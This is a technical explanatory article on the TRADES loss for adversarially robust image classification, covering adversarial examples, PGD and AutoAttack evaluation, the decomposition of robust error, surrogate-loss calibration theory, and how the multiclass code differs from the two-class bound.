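# The TRADES loss: balancing natural accuracy and robustness in adversarial training

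## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the accuracy it costs

TRADES is a loss function for training image classifiers to give the right answer even when an image has been slightly altered. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* as a way to balance robustness to such alterations against accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training, the standard defence, improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy, and it gives the user little control over how much. TRADES adds a weight, β, to control the balance. Both methods remain in use. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence and run their experiments with both the standard version and TRADES.

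### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a class, such as "cat". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a "hardly perceptible perturbation", which they computed by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation also fooled a second network trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels wrongly, although a human eye cannot tell the two apart.

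A program cannot check whether a change is "hardly perceptible", so researchers limit the size of the change instead. Most of the TRADES results concern CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, one for each colour of each pixel. The usual rule lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 in either direction, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Programs rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes the limit 8/255, or about 0.031. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. An altered version x′ of an image x is admissible if ‖x′ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest change to any single number.

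The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by the full ε at once. Rotating the picture by a few degrees typically exceeds this limit, although people would still recognize the object. So ε is a rough measure of similarity, and robustness within it does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of change. The choice of ε also depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the common value is 0.3, nearly ten times as large.

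### Natural and robust error

Natural error is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share for which at least one admissible image, anywhere within the budget, gets a wrong label. Writing c(x) for the predicted class and y for the true one:

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr[\,c(x)\neq y\,], \qquad R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr[\,\exists\, x' :\ \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ c(x')\neq y\,]$$

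Natural accuracy is one minus natural error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error is always at least as large as natural error, because every budget allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged (x′ = x), so any image that counts towards natural error also counts towards robust error. At ε = 0 the two errors are equal. For larger ε, the gap between them is the boundary error, the share of images that the classifier gets right but misclassifies after some change within the budget.

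The gap between natural and robust accuracy can be very wide. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. In a test set of 10,000, that means it misclassified 1,270 images without an attack and another 4,150 under attack. The 45.8% is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find harmful perturbations that this one missed.

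### Softmax, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Training uses the network's probabilities rather than its error count, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the error count unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. The network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. For example, if the classes cat, dog and ship have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

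Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. If the network assigns 0.665 to cat and 0.090 to ship, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41 when the picture shows a cat and −ln 0.090 = 2.41 when it shows a ship. The loss falls to zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

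KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions, p and q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a perturbation changes the three scores to 0, 2 and 1. The probabilities for cat, dog and ship become 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the network predicts "dog". With p as the prediction on the original picture and q as the prediction on the perturbed one, the three terms are 1.33, −0.24 and −0.09, so the divergence is 1.00. Exchanging p and q gives 0.73, so their order in the loss matters. The divergence is zero only if the two predictions assign identical probabilities. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the divergence is 1.00 whether the picture shows a cat or a ship.

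### Searching for the worst perturbation

With 3,072 numbers to vary, there are too many admissible images to try them all, so attackers use the gradient of the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the single-step fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

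Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. With the settings Mądry and colleagues used for training on CIFAR-10, it runs as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 levels to each pixel value.
2. Holding the network's weights fixed, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each value by 2 levels, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
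4. Bring back to the limit any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original, and keep everything between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for seven rounds in all.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and a random shift moves it to 103. Three steps with positive gradients then take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts 109 to 108, the largest value the budget allows. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget applies to each pixel value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the most harmful change would move every value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD) by convention, since raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. PGD-20, a common test, takes 20 steps.

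The loss has many separate peaks, so only experiments can show whether PGD gets close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later tests showed that PGD was less reliable as a general measure of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident.

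Their replacement, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with a step size that halves when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR adjusts its steps in the same way but works on a loss that stays the same when the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
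- Square Attack uses no gradients at all, only random search, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This test lowered the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein examined.

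### Training on the perturbed images

Once an attack is available, one can train against it. PGD adversarial training seeks the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here f<sub>θ</sub>(x′) stands for the network's probabilities on the perturbed image and CE for the cross-entropy. The attacker's problem is the maximum inside the brackets, which PGD solves approximately, and the trainer's is the minimum outside. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs PGD on every image against the current weights, computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed copies, and updates the weights. The original images serve only as starting points for the search.

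Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so treating the perturbed copies as fixed during a weight update needs justification. Danskin's theorem provides it when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, and they justify the method by observing that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training. The strength of the attack also matters. When they trained with single-step perturbations at the full budget, the networks learned to handle those images but showed no robustness against PGD.

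The size of the network also matters. Small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input, even where ordinary training would have produced an accurate classifier. Two architectures recur in the TRADES literature, and both are residual networks, in which each block of layers computes a correction to its input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design. ResNet-18, the smaller of the two, has 18 layers of weights, and *Lecture Notes* (2023) puts its parameter count at over 10 million. WRN-34-10 is a much larger network of the type described in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), with 34 layers and ten times the usual width.

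### The cost, and the missing control

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural images by an amount that depends heavily on the task. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of natural images correctly without any defence and 87.3% after adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on WRN-34-10 and found a drop from 95.29% to 85.49%, but on MNIST their drop was only from 99.50% to 99.36%. The benefit of adversarial training is considerable, because PGD can reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 0%, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*.

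PGD adversarial training has no parameter for adjusting the tradeoff between natural accuracy and robustness. Its loss on an image can be high because the network misclassifies the original image, or because it classifies the original correctly but a perturbation changes the prediction. The single cross-entropy term doesn't separate these two errors. One can lower ε, but that changes the attack the network is meant to withstand.

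An older option is to train on a mixture of natural and adversarial images. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, presents PGD adversarial training as the case where the weight on natural images, α, is zero. Raising α restores some control over the balance between natural accuracy and robustness. But the adversarial part of the loss still compares the network's prediction with the true label, so it doesn't separate classifying an image correctly from keeping the prediction stable under perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, and measured 85.25% natural accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy under PGD-20, both slightly below the PGD-trained network. They report only one configuration, so their result doesn't show how other weights would perform.

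### The TRADES loss

Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu, Jiantao Jiao, Eric Xing, Laurent El Ghaoui and Michael Jordan released their paper on TRADES in January 2019 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that year. An entry built on the method had already won a competition in 2018. TRADES stands for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". A surrogate loss is a differentiable quantity minimised in place of the error count.

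In words, the loss is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, plus β times the largest KL divergence that any admissible perturbation can open up between the network's prediction on the unaltered image and its prediction on the perturbed one. As a formula, in the notation that Su and colleagues and most later work use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

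In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ instead of β, and their main experiments use β = 1 and β = 6. Only the cross-entropy term involves the label. If the perturbation in the cat example was the worst one available, the cross-entropy term is 0.41 and the divergence is 1.00, so the loss is about 1.4 at β = 1 and 6.4 at β = 6. At β = 0, only ordinary training remains. The penalty alone would be useless, since a network that gives every picture the same probabilities has a divergence of zero.

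## From robust error to a loss that can be minimised

The argument behind TRADES starts with only two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The classifier computes a score f(x) for each image and predicts the class with the same sign as the score. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin, yf(x), which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. For example, a score of 3 on an image of class −1 gives a margin of −3. A margin of zero counts as an error.

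### Splitting robust error into two parts

An image x with label y counts towards robust error if yf(x′) ≤ 0 for some admissible x′. This can happen in two ways:

- The classifier gets x itself wrong. Then x′ = x already meets the condition. These images make up the natural error.
- The classifier gets x right, but some perturbation changes the prediction. Since f(x) and y have the same sign here, yf(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. These images make up the boundary error.

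No image belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f),\qquad R_{\text{bdy}}(f)=\Pr\big[\,yf(x)>0,\ \exists\,x':\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon,\ f(x)f(x')\le 0\,\big]$$

The equation is exact for every classifier and every data distribution. It also holds for more than two classes if a change of predicted class replaces the change of sign. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the sum is 12.7% + 41.5% = 54.2%.

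A classifier that predicts the same class everywhere has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. A classifier that predicts both classes must have a boundary, and for some distributions there is data near any boundary it could choose. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a family of smooth, symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian. If the classifier predicts each class half the time, then for small ε the share of data within ε of its boundary is at least a constant times ε. For a Gaussian with variance 1/(2π) in every coordinate, this share is smallest when the boundary is flat and passes through the centre. About 2ε of the data then lies within Euclidean distance ε of the boundary, which is 2% at ε = 0.01, in any number of dimensions.

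Once the two errors are separate, one can weight them and minimise R<sub>nat</sub> + β·R<sub>bdy</sub>. At β = 1 this sum is the robust error, and a larger β puts more weight on stability.

### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that the classifier with the lowest natural error can have the highest possible robust error. Data points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels alternate in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, starting with negative from 0 to 0.1 and positive from 0.1 to 0.2. The labels have no noise, so the Bayes classifier, which always predicts the likelier class, follows the stripes and makes no natural errors. But every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker who can move points by up to ε can change any prediction. For example, moving a point from 0.13 to 0.09 changes its prediction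 from positive to negative.

| | Bayes classifier | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |
| Natural error + β × boundary error | β | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier has the lower weighted sum when β is below 1/2, and the constant classifier does when β is above 1/2. So at β = 1, the better of the two is the constant classifier, which ignores its input.

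No third classifier does better than both. Each point x in a negative stripe has a partner x + ε in the positive stripe to its right. A classifier that gives both points the same class gets one of them wrong, which adds at least 1 to the loss. If it gets both right, the attacker can move each point onto the other, so both count towards the boundary error and the pair adds 2β. If it gets both wrong, the pair adds at least 2. Every pair therefore adds at least the smaller of 1 and 2β, and the average loss per point is at least the smaller of 1/2 and β. So as β rises on this data, the best classifier stays the same up to β = 1/2 and then jumps from one extreme to the other, instead of gradually trading accuracy for robustness. Whether real images resemble the stripes is disputed.

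### Surrogate losses and calibration

Directly minimising the number of errors is NP-hard in general, even at ε = 0, so training minimises a surrogate loss φ instead. With two classes, φ depends on the margin, and is large for wrong predictions and small for confident correct ones. The hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), is the easiest to work with. It is 0 at a margin of 2, 0.6 at a margin of 0.4 and 4 at a margin of −3.

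A surrogate is only useful if a low loss leads to the right class. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, gave the exact condition. Suppose an image has label +1 with probability η and label −1 otherwise. A score of α then costs, on average,

$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\varphi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

H(η) is the lowest expected loss over all scores, and H⁻(η) is the lowest expected loss over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less likely class. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2.

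For the hinge loss at η = 0.7, the average loss for scores α between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.4α, which reaches its minimum of 0.6 at α = 1. For scores of zero or less, the minimum is 1, at α = 0. Picking the wrong class therefore raises the average loss by at least 0.4 above its minimum. It also raises the error rate by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. The smallest increase in loss equals the increase in error rate for every η, because H(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η) and H⁻(η) = 1, so both increases are |2η − 1|.

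Calibration is a weak requirement. A convex loss meets it if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a convex, always decreasing loss that fails because it has a kink at zero. It equals e<sup>−2α</sup> for α ≤ 0 and e<sup>−α</sup> for α > 0. At η = 0.4, the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly zero, so it doesn't show that the negative class is likelier.

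### The ψ-transform

Calibration guarantees that the wrong class costs more. The ψ-transform measures how much more. Write θ = |2η − 1| for the increase in error from picking the wrong class, and let

$$\tilde\psi(\theta)=H^-\!\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big)-H\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big)$$

The function ψ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds this difference. For the hinge loss the difference is θ, which is already convex, so ψ(θ) = θ. The main result of Bartlett and colleagues is that every classifier satisfies

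$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\big)\le R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi$$

Here R<sub>φ</sub>(f) is the average surrogate loss, and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier could reach. The proof is short for the hinge loss. Where f picks the less likely class, the error is |2η − 1| above its minimum, and the hinge loss is at least |2η − 1| above its own minimum. Where f picks the more likely class, the error is at its minimum, and the hinge loss can't be below its own. Averaging over all images gives the inequality. For a curved ψ, the proof also needs Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that a convex function of an average is no larger than the average of the function's values.

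The guarantee depends strongly on the choice of φ. The last column of the table gives the largest excess error that the inequality allows when the surrogate loss is 0.01 above its minimum.

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 0.01 |
| Exponential | e<sup>−α</sup> | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e<sup>−α</sup>) | ½(1−θ)log₂(1−θ) + ½(1+θ)log₂(1+θ) | 0.12 |

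The logistic loss is two-class cross-entropy divided by ln 2, so that it equals 1 at a margin of zero. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for cross-entropy, the loss most people use, than for the hinge loss.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

The upper bound of Zhang and colleagues adds a second surrogate term for the boundary error. For any nonnegative, calibrated φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, any classifier, any distribution and any λ > 0,

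$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\varphi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

The proof has five steps:

1. Split the robust error: R<sub>rob</sub> − R\*<sub>nat</sub> = (R<sub>nat</sub> − R\*<sub>nat</sub>) + R<sub>bdy</sub>. This is exact.
2. Replace the excess natural error by ψ<sup>−1</sup>(R<sub>φ</sub> − R\*<sub>φ</sub>), using the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues. This can add slack, as the table of losses shows.
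3. Replace the boundary error by the share of all images within ε of the boundary, right or wrong. This drops the condition yf(x) > 0 and adds slack.
4. Rewrite that share as the average of an indicator that is 1 if some admissible x′ makes f(x′)f(x)/λ negative. Dividing by a positive λ doesn't change the sign, so apart from scores of exactly zero this step is exact.
5. Replace the indicator by φ. This adds slack again, since φ lies above the indicator.

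The last step requires φ to be at least 1 at zero and at every negative margin. All four losses in the table decrease as the margin grows, so they meet this condition if φ(0) ≥ 1. Bartlett and colleagues show that one can rescale any calibrated loss to meet it.

Five images of class +1 show where the slack comes from. The "nearby score" is the score, among all inputs within the perturbation budget of x, whose product with f(x) is smallest. The last column uses the hinge loss with λ = 1.

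| f(x) | Nearby score | Robust error | Count after step 3 (natural + near boundary) | Hinge terms (natural + penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0.4 + 0.7 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 3 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1.5 + 1.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 3 + 0 |

Step 3 wrongly counts the fourth image twice, once as a natural error and again because it lies near the boundary. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, this double counting could add up to 12.7 percentage points, raising the total from 54.2% to 66.9% if every misclassified image were within ε of the boundary. On the striped data, a classifier that predicts the opposite of every label has a robust error of 1, but the total after step 3 is 2.

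The double counting also affects training. In the fourth row, the perturbation moves the image to its correct class, but the penalty is still 1.5. Training can lower that penalty by making the wrong prediction more stable, which does not reduce robust error. The first term opposes this because it rewards a correct prediction on the unaltered image.

Later work identified the same weak point. The appendix of *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) attributes one inequality in its own bound on robust error to misclassified natural images near the boundary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) keeps a softened form of the dropped condition by weighting each image by twice the probability the network gives its true class. An image whose true class has probability 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2, and one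 at 0.9 gets 1.8.

### From the bound to a training objective

The bound suggests minimising the sum of its two surrogate terms, and for two classes this is the TRADES objective:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues leave ψ<sup>−1</sup> out of this objective to keep the implementation simple and rely on λ to compensate roughly, so the objective is not exactly the bound. With the hinge loss, ψ<sup>−1</sup> is the identity, so leaving it out changes nothing. With the logistic or exponential loss, the objective and the bound can rank two classifiers differently.

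The bound holds for every λ, so the theorem doesn't determine which one to use. A small λ removes the penalty on stable images and increases it on unstable ones. At λ = 0.1 the penalty falls from 0.7 to 0 for the second image in the table and rises from 3 to 21 for the third. At λ = 10 the two penalties are 0.97 and 1.2, so the objective penalises stable and unstable images almost equally. As λ grows further, the penalty approaches φ(0) for any fixed set of scores, and only the natural term still matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the striped example to lead to the Bayes classifier for very large λ and to the constant classifier for very small λ. For more than two classes, they compare probability vectors instead of multiplying scores and move 1/λ in front of the penalty, where it becomes the weight β.

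PGD adversarial training also minimises an upper bound on robust error, the average of the largest φ(yf(x′)), which involves no double counting. Zhang and colleagues object that this bound may be loose on complex problems and may not capture the trade-off. Either bound can be the lower one. For the third image in the table, the hinge loss under attack is 2, while the TRADES terms add up to 3. For an image with a score of 3 and a worst nearby score of 0.5, the loss under attack is 0.5 and the TRADES terms are both zero. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect TRADES to be easier to control, but it doesn't prove that the TRADES bound is closer to the robust error on a given dataset.

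### What "tight" means in Theorem 3.2

The published abstract of Zhang and colleagues describes the bound as the "tightest possible upper bound uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". The support for this is Theorem 3.2. Write P for the penalty term, the average of the largest φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ), and suppose that φ(α) tends to zero as α grows. Then for every θ between 0 and 1 and every ξ > 0, there are a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which R<sub>rob</sub>(f) − R\*<sub>nat</sub> = θ and

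$$\psi(\theta-P)\ \le\ R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi\ \le\ \psi(\theta-P)+\xi$$

The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one means that the bound is almost an equality for at least one combination of distribution, classifier and λ. The theorem does not establish how tight the bound is for typical data or trained classifiers.

The proof constructs such a case from two points and a classifier whose score is negative everywhere. At both points the positive class is at least as likely as the negative one, so the classifier never picks the more likely class and its natural error is high. Its boundary error is zero because its prediction never changes. Every product f(x′)f(x) is positive, and dividing it by a small enough λ makes it so large that φ is close to zero. The penalty almost disappears, leaving the inequality for natural error, which Bartlett and colleagues had already proved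 tight using the same kind of two-point construction.

The hinge loss makes the construction easy to follow. If every point has label +1 with probability 0.7 and the score is −0.01 everywhere, the natural and robust errors are both 0.7. The lowest possible natural error is 0.3, so the left side of Theorem 3.1 is 0.4. The average hinge loss is 0.7 × 1.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 1.004, and its minimum is 0.6. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty is φ(0.0001/0.0001) = φ(1) = 0, so the bound is 1.004 − 0.6 = 0.404. Moving the score closer to zero, and reducing λ to match, brings the bound arbitrarily close to 0.4.

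So the theorem proves that no function smaller than ψ<sup>−1</sup> gives a bound that holds for every distribution. It doesn't test the penalty, the new part of the bound, because the penalty vanishes in the proof. Nor does it rule out a smaller bound with a different penalty. For the hinge loss, multiplying each image's penalty by min(1, max(0, 1 + yf(x))) gives such a bound. This weight is 1 for every correctly classified image, so the result is still an upper bound on the boundary error. The weight falls to zero as the margin goes from 0 to −1, so the penalty counts for less on misclassified images. For the fourth image in the table, the total drops from 3 to 2.25. The new bound is never larger than the original, and it is continuous, with kinks like those of the hinge loss. It may be a worse objective for training, because the network can lower the weight by misclassifying an image more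 firmly, but it shows that "tightest possible" can't apply to the whole expression. The theorem is also specific to two classes. *THAT* (2021), which proposes an alternative for datasets with many classes, notes that the relaxation is no longer tight there.

### Whether a low surrogate loss leads to the best robust error

Theorem 3.1 compares the robust error with the lowest possible natural error. On the striped data, the lowest natural error is 0 and the lowest robust error is 1/2, so the difference between them is at least 1/2 for every classifier, and so is the bound. A practitioner would also want to know whether minimising a surrogate leads to the most robust classifier the data allow. Researchers call a loss consistent if minimising it always minimises the corresponding error.

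*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves that no convex surrogate is calibrated for robust error when the classifiers are linear. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) extended this result in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, showing that no convex surrogate can be calibrated or consistent in the adversarial setting. The argument for natural error chooses the best score for each point separately. This doesn't work under attack because the attacker can move a point to nearby inputs, so its loss also depends on the scores there.

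The stripes show how this happens with PGD adversarial training. Suppose the striped classifier gives every point the correct sign but a tiny score, +0.01 in the positive stripes and −0.01 in the negative ones. The attacker can always reach a neighbouring stripe, so the hinge loss under attack is 1.01 everywhere. The lowest possible average loss is 1, which a constant score of +1 achieves with a loss of 2 on half the points and 0 on the rest. Shrinking the striped classifier's scores further brings its loss arbitrarily close to this minimum, but its robust error stays at 1, twice that of the constant classifier. By contrast, the two-class TRADES objective at λ = 1 is about 2 for the striped classifier with tiny scores and 1 for the constant classifier, because the penalty on changes of sign is close to 1 even when the scores are tiny.

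Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes such failures as rather atypical. The paper builds on an earlier result that, for data with a probability density, a convex calibrated loss under attack is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is unique, apart from regions where the choice makes no difference. The stripes do not meet this condition, because always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are equally robust. Two equally common Gaussian classes with equal variance and means 2 apart do meet it as long as ε is below 1, since at ε = 1 the attacker can make the classes coincide.

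Frank also bounds how far the robust error exceeds its lowest possible value, rather than the lowest natural error. If the two classes are at least 2ε apart, this excess is at most the excess hinge loss under attack. If instead some class remains at least 75% likely at every point after the optimal attack, the excess is at most about 5.2 times the excess hinge loss. These results apply to the loss on perturbed images, φ(yf(x′)), not to the two-term TRADES objective.

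*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, by Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, proves that the TRADES loss is not H-consistent in general. H is the family of available classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture, and H-consistency means that reaching the lowest loss within the family also gives the lowest robust error within it. The minimiser of the TRADES loss therefore need not be the most robust network in the family, although the upper bound in Theorem 3.1 still holds throughout training. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) concludes that many other surrogate losses commonly used for robustness also lack this guarantee, and obtains positive results for several families only under additional assumptions about the data.

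### The check on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues measured how loose the bound is on one real task, telling 1s from 3s in MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the two-class objective with the hinge loss. The budget was ε = 0.1, a third of the usual value for this dataset. An ordinarily trained network had no errors and a hinge loss of 0.0 on the test images, so they set both R\*<sub>nat</sub> and R\*<sub>φ</sub> to zero. The left side of Theorem 3.1 is then the robust error, which they estimated with a 20-step PGD attack. They also used PGD to approximate the maximum in the penalty.

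| λ | Robust error | Natural hinge loss | Bound minus robust error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.00067 | 0.0067 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.00041 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.00037 | 0.0068 | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00034 | 0.0059 | 0.0125 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the differences as very small and conclude that the bound is tight. The differences are small in absolute terms, at about 0.006, but the robust error is also about 0.006, so the bound is roughly twice the robust error. On a task where nearly every image is far from the boundary, both sides of the inequality are close to zero, so the absolute gap between them must be small.

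The figures also show that at least nine tenths of the gap comes from step 5, which replaces the indicator with φ. Steps 2 and 3 together can't add more than the natural hinge loss, because step 2 adds the hinge loss minus the natural error and step 3 adds at most the natural error. The hinge loss is never below the error count, so the natural error is at most 0.00067. The experiment is therefore a weak test of double counting, since there were hardly any misclassified images to count twice. A network with a natural error of 12.7%, like the one on CIFAR-10, would be a much harder test of that step.

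## The loss for many classes: what the code computes

Theorem 3.1 applies to a classifier with a single score, whose sign gives the class. A CIFAR-10 network has ten scores, so there is no single product f(x)f(x′) whose sign reveals a changed prediction. Zhang and colleagues call their extension to many classes a heuristic. They replace φ with a loss L that compares two lists of probabilities, choose cross-entropy for it, and minimise

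$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The released code uses KL divergence in the penalty instead. The network's scores z on the natural image give the probabilities p, and its scores z′ on the perturbed image give p′. If y is the true class, the loss on one image is −ln p<sub>y</sub> + β·KL(p‖p′).

### From the theorem to the code

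| | Two-class bound | Paper's formula for many classes | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural term | ψ<sup>−1</sup>(R<sub>φ</sub> − R\*<sub>φ</sub>) | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Penalty | φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) | Cross-entropy between p and p′, times 1/λ | KL(p‖p′), times β |
| Penalty if p′ = p | φ(f(x)²/λ) | Entropy of p, times 1/λ | 0 |
| Does the penalty bound the boundary error? | Yes | Yes, if 1/λ is at least 1.44 | No, whatever the value of β |

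Dropping ψ<sup>−1</sup> matters most when the network is already accurate. For the logistic loss, the slope of ψ<sup>−1</sup> is 5.9 at an excess loss of 0.01 and 1 at 0.28. At 0.01, a small reduction in the natural loss therefore lowers the bound 5.9 times as much as the objective. With the same penalty weight, the bound places more emphasis on natural accuracy near the optimum than the objective does.

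Moving λ out of φ changes which images the penalty affects. Inside the hinge loss, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 removed the penalty of 0.7 on the stable image with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. With 1/λ outside the loss, the same change raises that penalty tenfold, to 7. A large β therefore also increases the penalty on images that no allowed perturbation can flip. The two-class bound still holds if the outside weight is at least 1, because the penalty on every flipped image is still at least 1.

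Because PGD only approximates the maximum, even a penalty that bounds the boundary error in theory may not do so in practice.

### Why KL divergence does not bound the boundary error

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by the entropy of the natural prediction, which measures how undecided the network is:

$$-\sum_k p_k\ln p'_k=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The search finds the same worst perturbation with either penalty because H(p) doesn't depend on x′. But the weight updates differ, since H(p) depends on the weights.

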